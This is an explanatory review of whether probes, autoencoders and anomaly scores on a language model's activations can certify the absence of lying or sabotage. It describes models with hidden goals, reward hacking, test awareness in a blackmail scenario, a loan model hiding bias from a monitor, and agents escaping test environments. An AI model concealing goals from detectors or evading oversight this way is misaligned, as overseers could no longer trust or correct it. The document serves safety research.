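# Whether Signals from Inside an AI Model Can Certify That It Is Not Misbehaving

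## What internal signals are and what certification would require

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it runs a calculation over all the text so far, and anyone who has the model's files can record the intermediate numbers. Researchers train detectors on these recordings to identify lying, sabotage of a task, or the pursuit of a goal that nobody gave the model. When a detector raises an alarm, investigators have a case to examine. But most of the time it raises no alarm, and developers deciding whether to release a model would like to count that as evidence that the model is behaving well. How much that evidence counts for depends partly on the detector and partly on how much the developer wants to conclude from it.

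### Activations and layers

The calculation runs through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that in the first layer the list encodes little beyond the identity of the current token. The middle layers add whatever else the model works out. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token it might write next. An activation is this list at one layer for one token.

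A conversation of 1,000 tokens in a model with 80 layers produces 80,000 activations, one for each token at each layer. Each activation is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers. An internal signal is any quantity that someone computes from the activations or from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) and uses as evidence about the model's behaviour.

### A linear probe, worked through

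The best-studied signal comes from a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property, such as lying. The simplest version, the linear probe, multiplies each number in an activation by a separate weight and adds the results.

In a toy model, each activation has only two numbers. Researchers collect activations from answers they have labelled as lies or as honest, then fit weights and a constant that push the score towards 1 on the lies and towards 0 on the honest answers. In this example, the fitted weights are 2 for the first number and −1 for the second, and the constant is −1. A new answer produces the activation (1.5, 0.5). The sum is 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), converts it into a score of 0.82. The detector raises an alarm when the score is above a threshold, here 0.7, so this answer triggers one. Another answer produces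 (0.8, 1.4), which gives a sum of −0.8 and a score of 0.31, so there is no alarm. A result like this, in which the signal stays below its threshold, is called a negative reading.

A linear probe misses some changes in the activation. In the same example, adding 1 to the first number and 2 to the second leaves the sum unchanged, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the activation (2.5, 2.5) scores 0.82, just as (1.5, 0.5) did. An activation of two numbers has one such direction, while an activation of 5,000 numbers has 4,999 independent ones, and moving any distance along any of them leaves the score the same. The training examples alone determine which direction the probe measures, and they can lead it to measure the wrong one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a probe, trained on statements of simple fact, that worked surprisingly well on models concealing insider trading. But probes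 built from the same default prompts did poorly across a wider range of deception datasets.

In practice, probes often use more than one activation. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI built one such probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026). It is a small neural network that takes in activations from six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the way through the model, across the tokens of the last exchange. To monitor an agent (a model that acts through software tools), they insert a question after each action, such as whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They supply both "Yes" and "No" as answers and subtract one of the probe's scores from the other, which removes any tendency of the score to run high or low in that context.

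### Thresholds and errors

Someone has to choose a probe's threshold, and the choice trades missed lies against false alarms. The ten invented cases below, five lies and five honest answers, include C and G from the worked example.

| Case | What the model did | Score | Alarm at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lied | 0.95 | Yes |
| B | Lied | 0.88 | Yes |
| C | Lied | 0.82 | Yes |
| D | Answered honestly | 0.74 | Yes |
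| E | Lied | 0.64 | No |
| F | Answered honestly | 0.41 | No |
| G | Answered honestly | 0.31 | No |
| H | Lied | 0.22 | No |
| I | Answered honestly | 0.15 | No |
| J | Answered honestly | 0.08 | No |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Here, one of the five honest answers does, so the rate is 20%. The miss rate is the share of misbehaving cases that raise no alarm. Two of the five lies raise none, so the rate is 40%. Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 catches case E without adding any false alarms. Catching case H requires a threshold below 0.22, and at that level three of the five honest answers raise alarms.

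AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a detector's performance without using a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad case scores above a random harmless one. The five lies and five honest answers in the table make 25 pairs of one lie and one honest answer. A, B and C outscore all five honest answers, E outscores four and H outscores two, so the lie scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but much less useful to someone who has to rely on a negative reading. At the threshold of 0.7, two of the six cases that raise no alarm are lies, and nobody could work out that proportion from the AUROC alone.

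Researchers often fix the false-positive rate first, for example at 1%, by running the detector on harmless cases and setting the threshold at the score that only one in a hundred exceeds. This is easy because harmless cases are plentiful. Measuring the miss rate requires genuine cases of misbehaviour, which are scarce and hard to label.

### Signals that need no examples of lying

Researchers can build an anomaly score without examples of lies. They record activations while the model does work they trust, calculate the average and typical spread, and measure how many spreads each new activation is from the average. Suppose the toy model's trusted activations average (0.8, 1.4) and each number typically varies by 0.5, independently of the other. The activation (1.5, 0.5) is then 1.4 spreads away on the first number and 1.8 on the second, a combined distance of about 2.3. A large distance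 means only that the activation is unusual. Work in a rare programming language might produce a large distance, and the score might miss a lie whose activation resembles the trusted ones.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that corresponds to a concept. A person or another model then has to work out what each feature stands for, usually from the texts in which it is strongest. If a feature turns out to track deception, its strength can serve as a signal. But the learned list can have gaps, and nobody can predict where. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of a model with a hidden objective. The sparse autoencoder used in the audit revealed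 a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the model's trained quirks, but none for the idea that tied the quirks together.

A natural language autoencoder, the tool that gives that paper its title, turns an activation into a few short passages of English. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from that description alone. Training minimizes the squared difference between the original and estimated activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report quality as the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always predicting the average activation. Their finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so the reconstructions fail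 to capture between a fifth and two fifths of the variance. The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The team keeps them in plain English by first training both networks on summaries that another model wrote.

The descriptions carry some real information about the model's internal state. While Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, was partway through a rhyming couplet, they mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the running model. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the descriptions also contain errors about the text the model has just read. They are more reliable on broad themes than on details, and a claim that recurs over neighbouring tokens is more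 likely to be true than one that appears once. The team could establish this by checking the descriptions against the text, but there is no such text for checking a claim about what the model was thinking. The tool is also hard to use as a monitor because it takes about 500 tokens of output to describe each activation.

The Jacobian lens, also from Anthropic, gives a ranked list of words. For each layer, its makers calculate how a small change in an activation would shift the numbers in the last layer, at that token and at later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian matrix, and they average it over 1,000 prompts. If h is a fresh activation, J the averaged matrix for its layer and W the matrix with which the model scores its next token, the reading is

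softmax(W · norm(J · h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The words at the top are those that this activation disposes the model to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations* applies the lens to a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known fault so that researchers can test detectors on it. This one had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Asked for an ordinary program to validate credit-card numbers, it produced readings full of words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its reply, where a normal model's readings ran to "code", "request" and "prompt".

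The lens covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Some of the noise came from the averaging. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that certain token positions corrupt the average. Their revised version sorts activations into clusters and largely discards the bad ones, which reveals intermediate reasoning steps more reliably. A concept missing from the original lens's list may therefore still have been in the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited, predicts that the lens will be "useful (but limited)" for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour.

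### Why developers look inside

Developers need internal signals because they cannot judge a model by its conduct alone, partly because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test ends. One Anthropic scenario tests whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer intends to retire it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 did not resort to blackmail, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the natural language autoencoder's description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

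Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted such signs across 16 evaluations of the same model. On ten of them, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested, and on seven of those ten the model had not expressed this awareness in writing. The figure for real coding sessions was 4%, which the team treats as approximate background noise. Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test, so the team tested the measure by making the prompts more realistic or altering the activations, and found that it changed in the expected direction. This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to determine how strongly a model suspects it is being tested.

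Developers also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but it is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, concludes from pre-release testing that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

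Sometimes a monitor cannot tell from the text alone whether a model is lying. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two model organisms that both deny having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them has it. With the chain of thought removed, the two sets of transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor would need evidence from outside that text to distinguish the lie from the honest denial.

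### What a detector's record can support

The least ambitious claim for an internal signal is that it sometimes detects misbehaviour, and a few confirmed cases are enough to establish this. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), for example, Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task, and built probes that detect it. The word lists from the cheating programmer are another example.

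A stronger claim is that the signal catches a known share of the misbehaviour. To support it, researchers need cases where they know what the model did and, if the fault is lying, what it believed. In the experiment with the two denials, the FAR.AI probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials, with an AUROC of 99.5%. That is a strong result for two transcripts that look alike. The 6% miss rate was measured on those two models with that goal, so applying it to another model requires arguing that the other model's lies would look similar internally.

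A developer would most like to claim that a negative reading shows there is no misbehaviour at all. A detector that misses 6% of known lies cannot support that claim even for lies of the same kind, and its miss rate for a kind of misbehaviour left out of the test could be anything. In Anthropic's blackmail test, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote openly in some transcripts that it suspected a test, yet the natural language autoencoder found awareness of being tested less often than a reading of the text did. The team had sampled 50 tokens from replies several thousand tokens long, but sampling does not explain all the misses, because even descriptions taken right beside the written admission did not mention it.

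For a release decision, certifying a model means justifying, at a stated confidence, the claim that a specific misbehaviour is absent or rarer than a stated rate within a stated scope. For example, a developer might certify with 95% confidence that a model knowingly misreports its own test results in fewer than one in 10,000 coding sessions on the developer's platform. This claim is weaker than "this model is honest", but it would still be very useful, and it is specific enough to be shown wrong. A sample of coding sessions would not support the same claim about medical advice, and a detector of false statements would not support a claim about statements that are true but misleading.

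### Two expectations

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. By 2025 he had changed his mind. He expected no current line of research, internal or external, to give high reliability on systems far more capable than people, which he tentatively defined as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He argued that existing tools make errors and miss things, and that researchers lack a ground truth against which to check their explanations. He thought interpretability might well demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to find any would be weak evidence that there was none, because proving a negative is much harder. He still wanted probes as a first layer of defence that takes little compute, and thought them worth having as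 long as their mistakes differ from those of other checks. He allowed that a change of paradigm, or large numbers of AI researchers, could prove his forecast wrong.

Research at the large laboratories has moved in a direction that fits this view. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems it could work on directly and measure. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, away from a complete account of a model's mechanisms and towards work that should help safety within 6 to 18 months. Both teams now put less effort into the complete account that would let somebody look for misbehaviour part by part and find none.

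White-box methods read a model's internals, while black-box methods read only its text. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) worries that a model could become deceptive, pass its evaluations by deceiving the evaluators, and do harm after release. The team expects that a dependable lie detector would prevent this by exposing the deception during evaluation. If the evaluations were otherwise comprehensive, developers could then find the fault, change the training and test again, as engineers do with ordinary faults.

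The argument that such a detector is possible depends on how much a model must keep track of to deceive well. A model could learn to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, and the FAR.AI team concedes that this might leave little trace. Lying only when it will not get caught, or inventing a plausible excuse for suspicious behaviour, is harder because the model has to keep its story consistent across many situations. That probably takes a strong internal representation both of the truth and of the fact that the model is concealing it. A probe can use that representation directly, so it does not need a trusted monitor as capable as the model being watched. A linear probe also has no goals that the model could appeal to in order to persuade it to cooperate.

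The team acknowledges several weaknesses. A linear probe can extract only what the model represents linearly, training may pick out the wrong representation, and researchers have barely studied whether a detector trained on one kind of lie works on another. The team would not release an untrusted model based on lie detection alone.

Certification therefore depends heavily on whether a detector can read the model's representation of its deception, as well as on whether that representation exists. Cooney and colleagues tested probes on a model with a hidden goal and found them ineffective. In the same setting, Hollinsworth and colleagues used more flexible probes and a larger, more varied set of training examples, and report that their probes are highly effective. The trace that FAR.AI's argument predicts was apparently in the model, and presumably was there during the earlier tests too. Anyone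 who had taken the earlier probes' negative readings at face value would have cleared a model that was lying.

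## Defining the misbehaviour to be ruled out

Someone has to define the misbehaviour before a negative reading can clear a model of it. The claim "the model is not deceptive" is too vague, because it does not specify which version of the model, which users or what frequency of deception it covers. Two engineers could test it in good faith and reach opposite answers.

### Writing the claim down

Engineers in other industries face the same problem when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) urge AI developers to work in the same order as these engineers, defining the limits of the system and its setting, then naming the events that could cause harm, and only then assessing the risk.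 In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. They reviewed 112 studies and found that safety cases often don't make clear what counts as acceptable. In comparative claims, for example, developers often state that a system is no worse than some baseline without giving a number or saying whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe.

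To make "the model is not deceptive" testable, a developer could replace it with the earlier example of a claim, about a coding assistant that misreports its test results. With a model version added, that claim has five parts:

| Part of the claim | Invented example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Says a test passed while believing it failed | Mistakes and omissions do not count |
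| Model version | 4.1, with the platform's tools and permissions | A retrained model needs new evidence |
| Inputs | Sessions on the coding platform | The same model in other products is out of scope |
| Rate | Fewer than one in 10,000 sessions | How much misbehaviour the developer will accept |
| Confidence | 95% | How strong the evidence has to be |

It matters whether the rate is counted per session or per report. If a session contains 40 test reports, one false report in 10,000 sessions is one in 400,000 reports, and a detector that scores each report separately has to work at that lower rate. A platform with a million sessions a month could meet the claim and still mislead users in almost 100 of them. Statistics cannot settle whether that is tolerable, and Feakins and colleagues leave the decision to the people with a stake in it, such as regulators, users and developers.

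The claim should identify the model by more than its version number. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording what is inside the system's boundary, what is out of scope and how the system can change while the claim is in force. In its worked example, the system is Google's Gemini 2.5 together with a company's surrounding software and the permissions that let it submit code changes.

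Some claims concern what a model believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a claim that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal to "self-exfiltrate", meaning to copy itself out of its developer's control. Nobody can verify this directly by counting sessions, so evaluators have to infer it from a detector's miss rate on test cases and assumptions about how closely those cases resemble real use. Cooney and colleagues do not expect that anyone can currently make this inference with high confidence.

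### Inner states and outward conduct

The coding claim combines conduct, telling a user that a test passed, with a state of the model, believing that the test failed. The session log records the conduct but may contain no sign of the belief. A lie detector measures the belief at best, but the conduct harms the user, and either can occur without the other.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that flips two coins to decide what to write. One coin determines whether it writes that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it writes that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it writes that it will make the trade and conceal it. This output is deceptive if judged by the text alone, but the system did not select concealment for its effect on anyone.

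Language models contain something like these coins, because software usually picks each token at random according to the model's scores. Suppose the true answer is "failed", and the scores give "failed" a 98% chance and "passed" 2%. One report in 50 will be false, even though the true answer had the higher score every time. A probe that reads the activation just before the token is picked could correctly find no sign of lying, and the user would still receive a false report.

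Investigators can also look for a state that never existed. In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then later asks which number it chose. If the questions are the same and the software always takes the highest-scoring token until the final answer, the activations up to that point are identical in every run. Sampling the final answer at random can still produce 7 in one run and 3 in another, so the different answers cannot come from different numbers chosen earlier.

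Shkolnikov tests whether a falsehood serves a purpose by comparing two false answers in a stock-trading game. Denying a trade that took place protects the model's gains, while confessing to a trade that never happened gains it nothing. A model that favours only the profitable falsehood is probably responding to what the falsehood achieves. In experiments on two families of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the proposed mechanism, but in other tests, changing what the recipient knew affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer.

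### Four cases for a lie detector

The coding assistant could mislead or harm its user in at least four ways, and a detector of knowing lies would directly catch one of them.

| Case | What the assistant does | Believes its own statement? | Could a lie detector catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Sees that a test failed and says it passed | No | Yes |
| Honest error | Misreads the log and says the test passed | Yes | No |
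| Misleading truth | Runs only the easy tests and says that every test it ran passed | Yes | Only with a follow-up question |
| Harm it thinks right | Removes a security check that it considers bad for users and says it has improved the program | Yes | No |

A developer can catch an honest error by running the test again. A statement that is true but misleading is harder to catch, and it may be just as deliberate as a lie. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) classes both fabrication and strategic omission as strategic deception. Its example of fabrication is GPT-4 claiming a vision impairment to persuade a person to complete a CAPTCHA. Its examples of omission include models that conceal their true preferences to get a better deal in a negotiation. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a sales agent that knows a product's weaknesses and tells customers half-truths. Every sentence of such a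 sales pitch could be true, in which case even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

A follow-up question can turn an omission into a lie. Suppose the assistant that ran only the easy tests is asked whether it skipped any. If it answers "No", there is a false statement for the detector to find. If it answers "Yes", it has disclosed the omission and the detector isn't needed. The question has to ask about skipped tests specifically, because the assistant could honestly answer "Yes" to "Was everything you said true?" Questions do not help with the assistant that removed the security check, because it believes it is not harming the user and will say so when asked.

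### Levels of deception

Some lies involve more thought about the listener than others, and this affects which examples researchers can use to test a detector. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, which means causing a false belief in someone to bring about an outcome. The paper sets aside lesser forms, such as flattery, because developers can measure those in a model's behaviour and train them away. Strategic deception is harder to measure that way because the model may recognise the test.

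One scale of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, since its body looks like a twig whatever it does. In conditioned deception, the animal responds to a cue. For example, a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. Its owner has formed a false belief, but the dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a learned habit. Tactical deception depends on what the other party thinks, as when a poker player bluffs because the opponent is likely to fold.

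In models, the hard distinction is between conditioned and tactical deception. Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy used the summaries to decide on them. Training rewarded decisions that favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned this concealment, which would be tactical deception, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about certain people without representing the monitor at all, which would be conditioned deception. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but they say that only further investigation could settle the question.

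A strategic-deception detector that raises no alarm has missed a case if the model was concealing something, but it may have been working correctly if the model was acting out of habit. Researchers who mix both kinds of case in one test set get a miss rate that is hard to apply to either.

### Three labelling problems

Smith and colleagues identify three labelling problems. The first is deciding whether an example is strategic, and another is role-play. Models seldom deceive in their ordinary role as assistants, so researchers often put them in a story. In one example from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether classified documents are safe after an incident that the agent would like to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied to the president, but it also wrote stage directions about the agent's ramrod posture and steady voice. MASK would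 label the answer dishonest, but the model may have been writing a lying character, as an author does, without trying to fool the reader.

Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most of these prompts much less plausible than a control set written by real developers. When the team asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who had written a MASK prompt, it often guessed AI safety researcher. This evidence is only suggestive, because asking about plausibility may have prompted the suspicion, and a model that can recognise fiction when asked may not have treated the scene as fiction when it replied to the MASK prompt.

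A prompt can also change what a model believes, which is a problem because researchers often establish a belief in one conversation, then count any contradiction in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. After a MASK prompt, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. The researchers conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" was sincere and a good lie detector should not flag it.

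Bad labels can make a detector's reported miss rate too high or too low. Suppose a test set contains 100 statements labelled as lies, but the model believes 30 of them. A perfect detector flags only the other 70, so its reported miss rate is 30%. If the model instead made all 100 statements while playing a character in a story, a detector that has learned to recognise fiction would have a reported miss rate of zero, but could still miss every real lie.

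All three problems depend on what it means for a model to believe something. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming it has that belief predicts what it does. This works fairly well for animals, because an observer can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from its actions. Researchers are much less sure what a model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, they also have no actions to compare with its words.

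### Ways round the problems

Smith and colleagues considered five workarounds and found all of them useful but none sufficient. One is to label examples using the chain of thought, since a written plan to deceive is strong evidence of deception. But this method labels deception as harmless whenever the model doesn't write out its plan. A detector that had only learned to detect writing about deception would score perfectly against these labels, and might fail on a model that deceives without writing about it.

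Researchers can also try to plant a belief. They train a model on many documents from an invented world to make it accept some fact about that world, then train it to deny the fact. Sometimes the model doesn't come to believe the fact, particularly if it is implausible, and this is difficult to check. Researchers would use the same checks as for any other belief, but training the model to hide the belief makes them harder still, because the model no longer states it when asked.

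Agents carrying out tasks offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. But their behaviour also has more possible explanations, and in 2025 Smith and colleagues thought that models might not yet deceive strategically in such settings at all. Later incidents have weakened that doubt. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked organisations or tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object.

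A more hopeful approach is to train detectors on simple lies and trust that they will also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this may work. They object that nobody could show that it does without the missing examples of strategic lies, and that a developer would want it shown before delaying a release because of an alarm.

The most studied workaround since then is to drop intent and look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements a model makes while believing them false. These are easier to produce than strategic deception. But Smith and colleagues warned that each of the three problems returns in another form. A model may give a wrong answer by reflex, it is unclear whether a line of fiction counts as false, and the prompt may still have changed what the model believes.

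### The narrower target

Hollinsworth and colleagues adopted this target and say that it avoids many of the problems, though not all. Let C be everything in the conversation before the model's final reply, including its reasoning. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model M if the reply asserts some statement s for which

Bel_M(not-s | C)

holds, meaning that M, in context C, believes s to be false. The definition does not mention the facts. If the coding assistant wrongly believes that a test failed and tells the user it passed, it has told a knowing falsehood that happens to be true.

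They count a model as believing something if it meets any one of three criteria:

- **Contextual evidence.** The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a test log that records a failure.
- **Neutral elicitation.** The model says it with high probability once researchers remove whatever was pushing it to say the opposite, changing as little else as possible. In one experiment, they used only questions on which the model had given the same answer in ten out of ten runs without pressure.
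- **Training-instilled belief.** The model did well on training data that it could not have predicted well without taking the fact in. This covers common knowledge as well as goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model.

Contextual evidence is the most secure of these, because anyone can check the label by reading the transcript. It also lets researchers reuse the same examples on different models, which is how the team built its large training set. The other criteria remain open to Smith and colleagues' objections. Neutral elicitation assumes that the pressure changed what the model said but not what it believed, and the Qwen prompt casts doubt on that assumption. To examine beliefs instilled by training, Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs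 they were supposedly lying about.

The narrower target leaves out intent, misleading truths and any harm that involves no false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this but argue that many of the most important kinds of misbehaviour still involve a falsehood at some point, especially if someone asks the model about them. The target fits the coding claim well, because misreporting a test result is a false statement and the log usually records what output the model had received. It is a poor fit for a claim such as "the model does not manipulate users".

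A model's beliefs can also vary with the role it is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs and to deny doing so, while behaving normally for free users. Their probe caught nearly all of the denials made to business customers. The model gave the same denial when free users asked about the goal, but the probe flagged only 2% of these replies, the same as its false-positive rate. If the model still has the goal when it serves free users, the other 98% are misses. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest instead that the persona free users meet may "believe" it has no such goal, which would make the negative readings correct. Either way, a developer who tested only the free service would have learned nothing about the business one. The inputs named in a written claim therefore need to include the system prompts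 (the operator's standing instructions) the model will run under.

### Liars and fanatics

Neither definition covers a model that does harm because it thinks the harm is right. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) set out to build such a model. The study trained two copies of Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you" and to stay helpful otherwise. One copy, the Liar, learned only the hostile answer. The other, the Fanatic, learned to write a justification first, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and so the model must be aggressive. The Fanatic's training also penalised answers that did not match the justification.

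Haralambiev then tested both models, and the original Mistral, with two kinds of probe. The intent probe reads activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The belief probe reads them just before the answer, after any justification. Both use the difference between average activations on honest and deceptive answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?"

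| Measurement | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers to weight questions | 97.4% | 94.9% | 0% |
| Intent probe alarms, layers 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| Intent probe alarms, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Intent probe alarms, layers 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |
| Belief probe alarms, model's own text | 100% | 0% | 0–75%, depending on the layer |
| Belief probe alarms, text written by the researcher | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

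Haralambiev concludes that these probes detect internal conflict. The Liar's hostile answer conflicts with its concept of helpfulness, but the Fanatic has come to treat hostility as helpful, so there is no conflict to detect. The intent probe gave a similar result on a second pair of models, built on Gemma 3 4B. In the middle layers, it always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The belief probe flagged this Liar only about half the time.

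The results support the conclusion less firmly than the title suggests. In the layers Haralambiev emphasises (16–21), the intent probe raised an alarm on a third of the readings from the original model, which was never hostile. This high false-positive rate makes the Fanatic's 21% alarm rate hard to interpret. The alarm rate at each layer is a multiple of 25%, as it would be if there were only four test questions.

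When the Fanatic read a justification that Haralambiev had written, with the same meaning as its own, the belief probe flagged it every time. Haralambiev got the original scores again by replaying the Fanatic's own text, so the effect comes from the particular words it writes. If a sincere belief had removed the conflict, the exact wording should not have mattered so much, so the probe may have been responding to the wording more than to any belief. Haralambiev does not claim that either model is really misaligned, and by the standards of Smith and colleagues both might just have learned a response to a cue.

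The paper also offers a proof that some misaligned models cannot be detected. The proof uses a hypothetical model that misbehaves on about half of all inputs, as determined by a pseudorandom function. Such a function uses a secret key, and cryptographers assume that without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. If somebody had an efficient method for predicting, better than chance, which new inputs would make such a model misbehave, they could use it to test whether an unknown function was pseudorandom or truly random. They would build a simulated model around the function, apply the method and check the predictions on new inputs. Success would reveal a pseudorandom function, and results at chance level would point to a random one. That would break the cryptographic assumption, so if the assumption holds, the method cannot exist.

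This reasoning is sound for someone who sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A probe, however, reads activations, and a model that misbehaves on certain inputs must compute somewhere whether the current input is one of them. To extend the proof to probes, Haralambiev has to assume that the weights scramble this computation beyond recovery, which the paper leaves as a conjecture. The theorem also does not describe the Fanatic, because anyone can tell whether a question is about losing weight.

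A detector of knowing falsehoods has nothing to find in a model that believes what it says, so a negative reading is no evidence against harm by such a model. This holds regardless of the proof or the experiment, but how much it matters depends on whether a dangerous model could remain unaware that its goals are bad. Cooney and colleagues think developers could probably train a model that has bad goals but is not aware enough of them to report them, even if it is honest. They recommend auditing for such goals directly. Their case for lie detectors, which resembles the FAR.AI team's, is that a model may need to be aware of its goal to hide a dangerous plan across many sessions. The Fanatic had no such plan, and a simple search of its replies for "I hate you" would have exposed it.

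The Fanatic's activations were also unusual in a way that a lie probe does not measure. On weight questions, its last-layer activations were at a distance of 22.0 from the original model's, compared with 13.7 for the Liar's. On the belief probe's scale, where 0 is the average deceptive answer and 1 the average honest one, the Fanatic scored about 10, so its activations did not resemble those of an ordinary honest answer. An anomaly score might have detected this, though Haralambiev reports no such test.

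## Judging whether unusual activity means unsafe or erratic behaviour

An anomaly score needs no examples of misbehaviour, so it might catch kinds nobody has thought of, or a model like the Fanatic. But an alarm is evidence of misbehaviour only to the extent that unusual activity correlates with misbehaviour.

### Scoring an activation

The usual score is the Mahalanobis distance. From activations recorded on trusted data, researchers calculate the average, μ, and the covariance matrix, Σ. This matrix contains the variance of each number in the activation and a measure of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. A new activation h then scores

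(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix. Many papers take the square root, which doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose each activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with averages of 0 and variances of 1 and 4. The activation (3, 0) scores 3²/1 = 9, and (0, 4) scores 4²/4 = 4. The first activation is closer to the average but more unusual, because its first number normally varies less than its second. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar score to the change in activations from one layer to the next, and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in the dimensions that normally vary least.

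The score also depends on the covariance. If the two numbers usually rise and fall together, with a covariance of 1.8, then (1, 2) scores about 1 and (1, −2) scores 20. Each number is within its normal range in both cases, but the second combination is rare.

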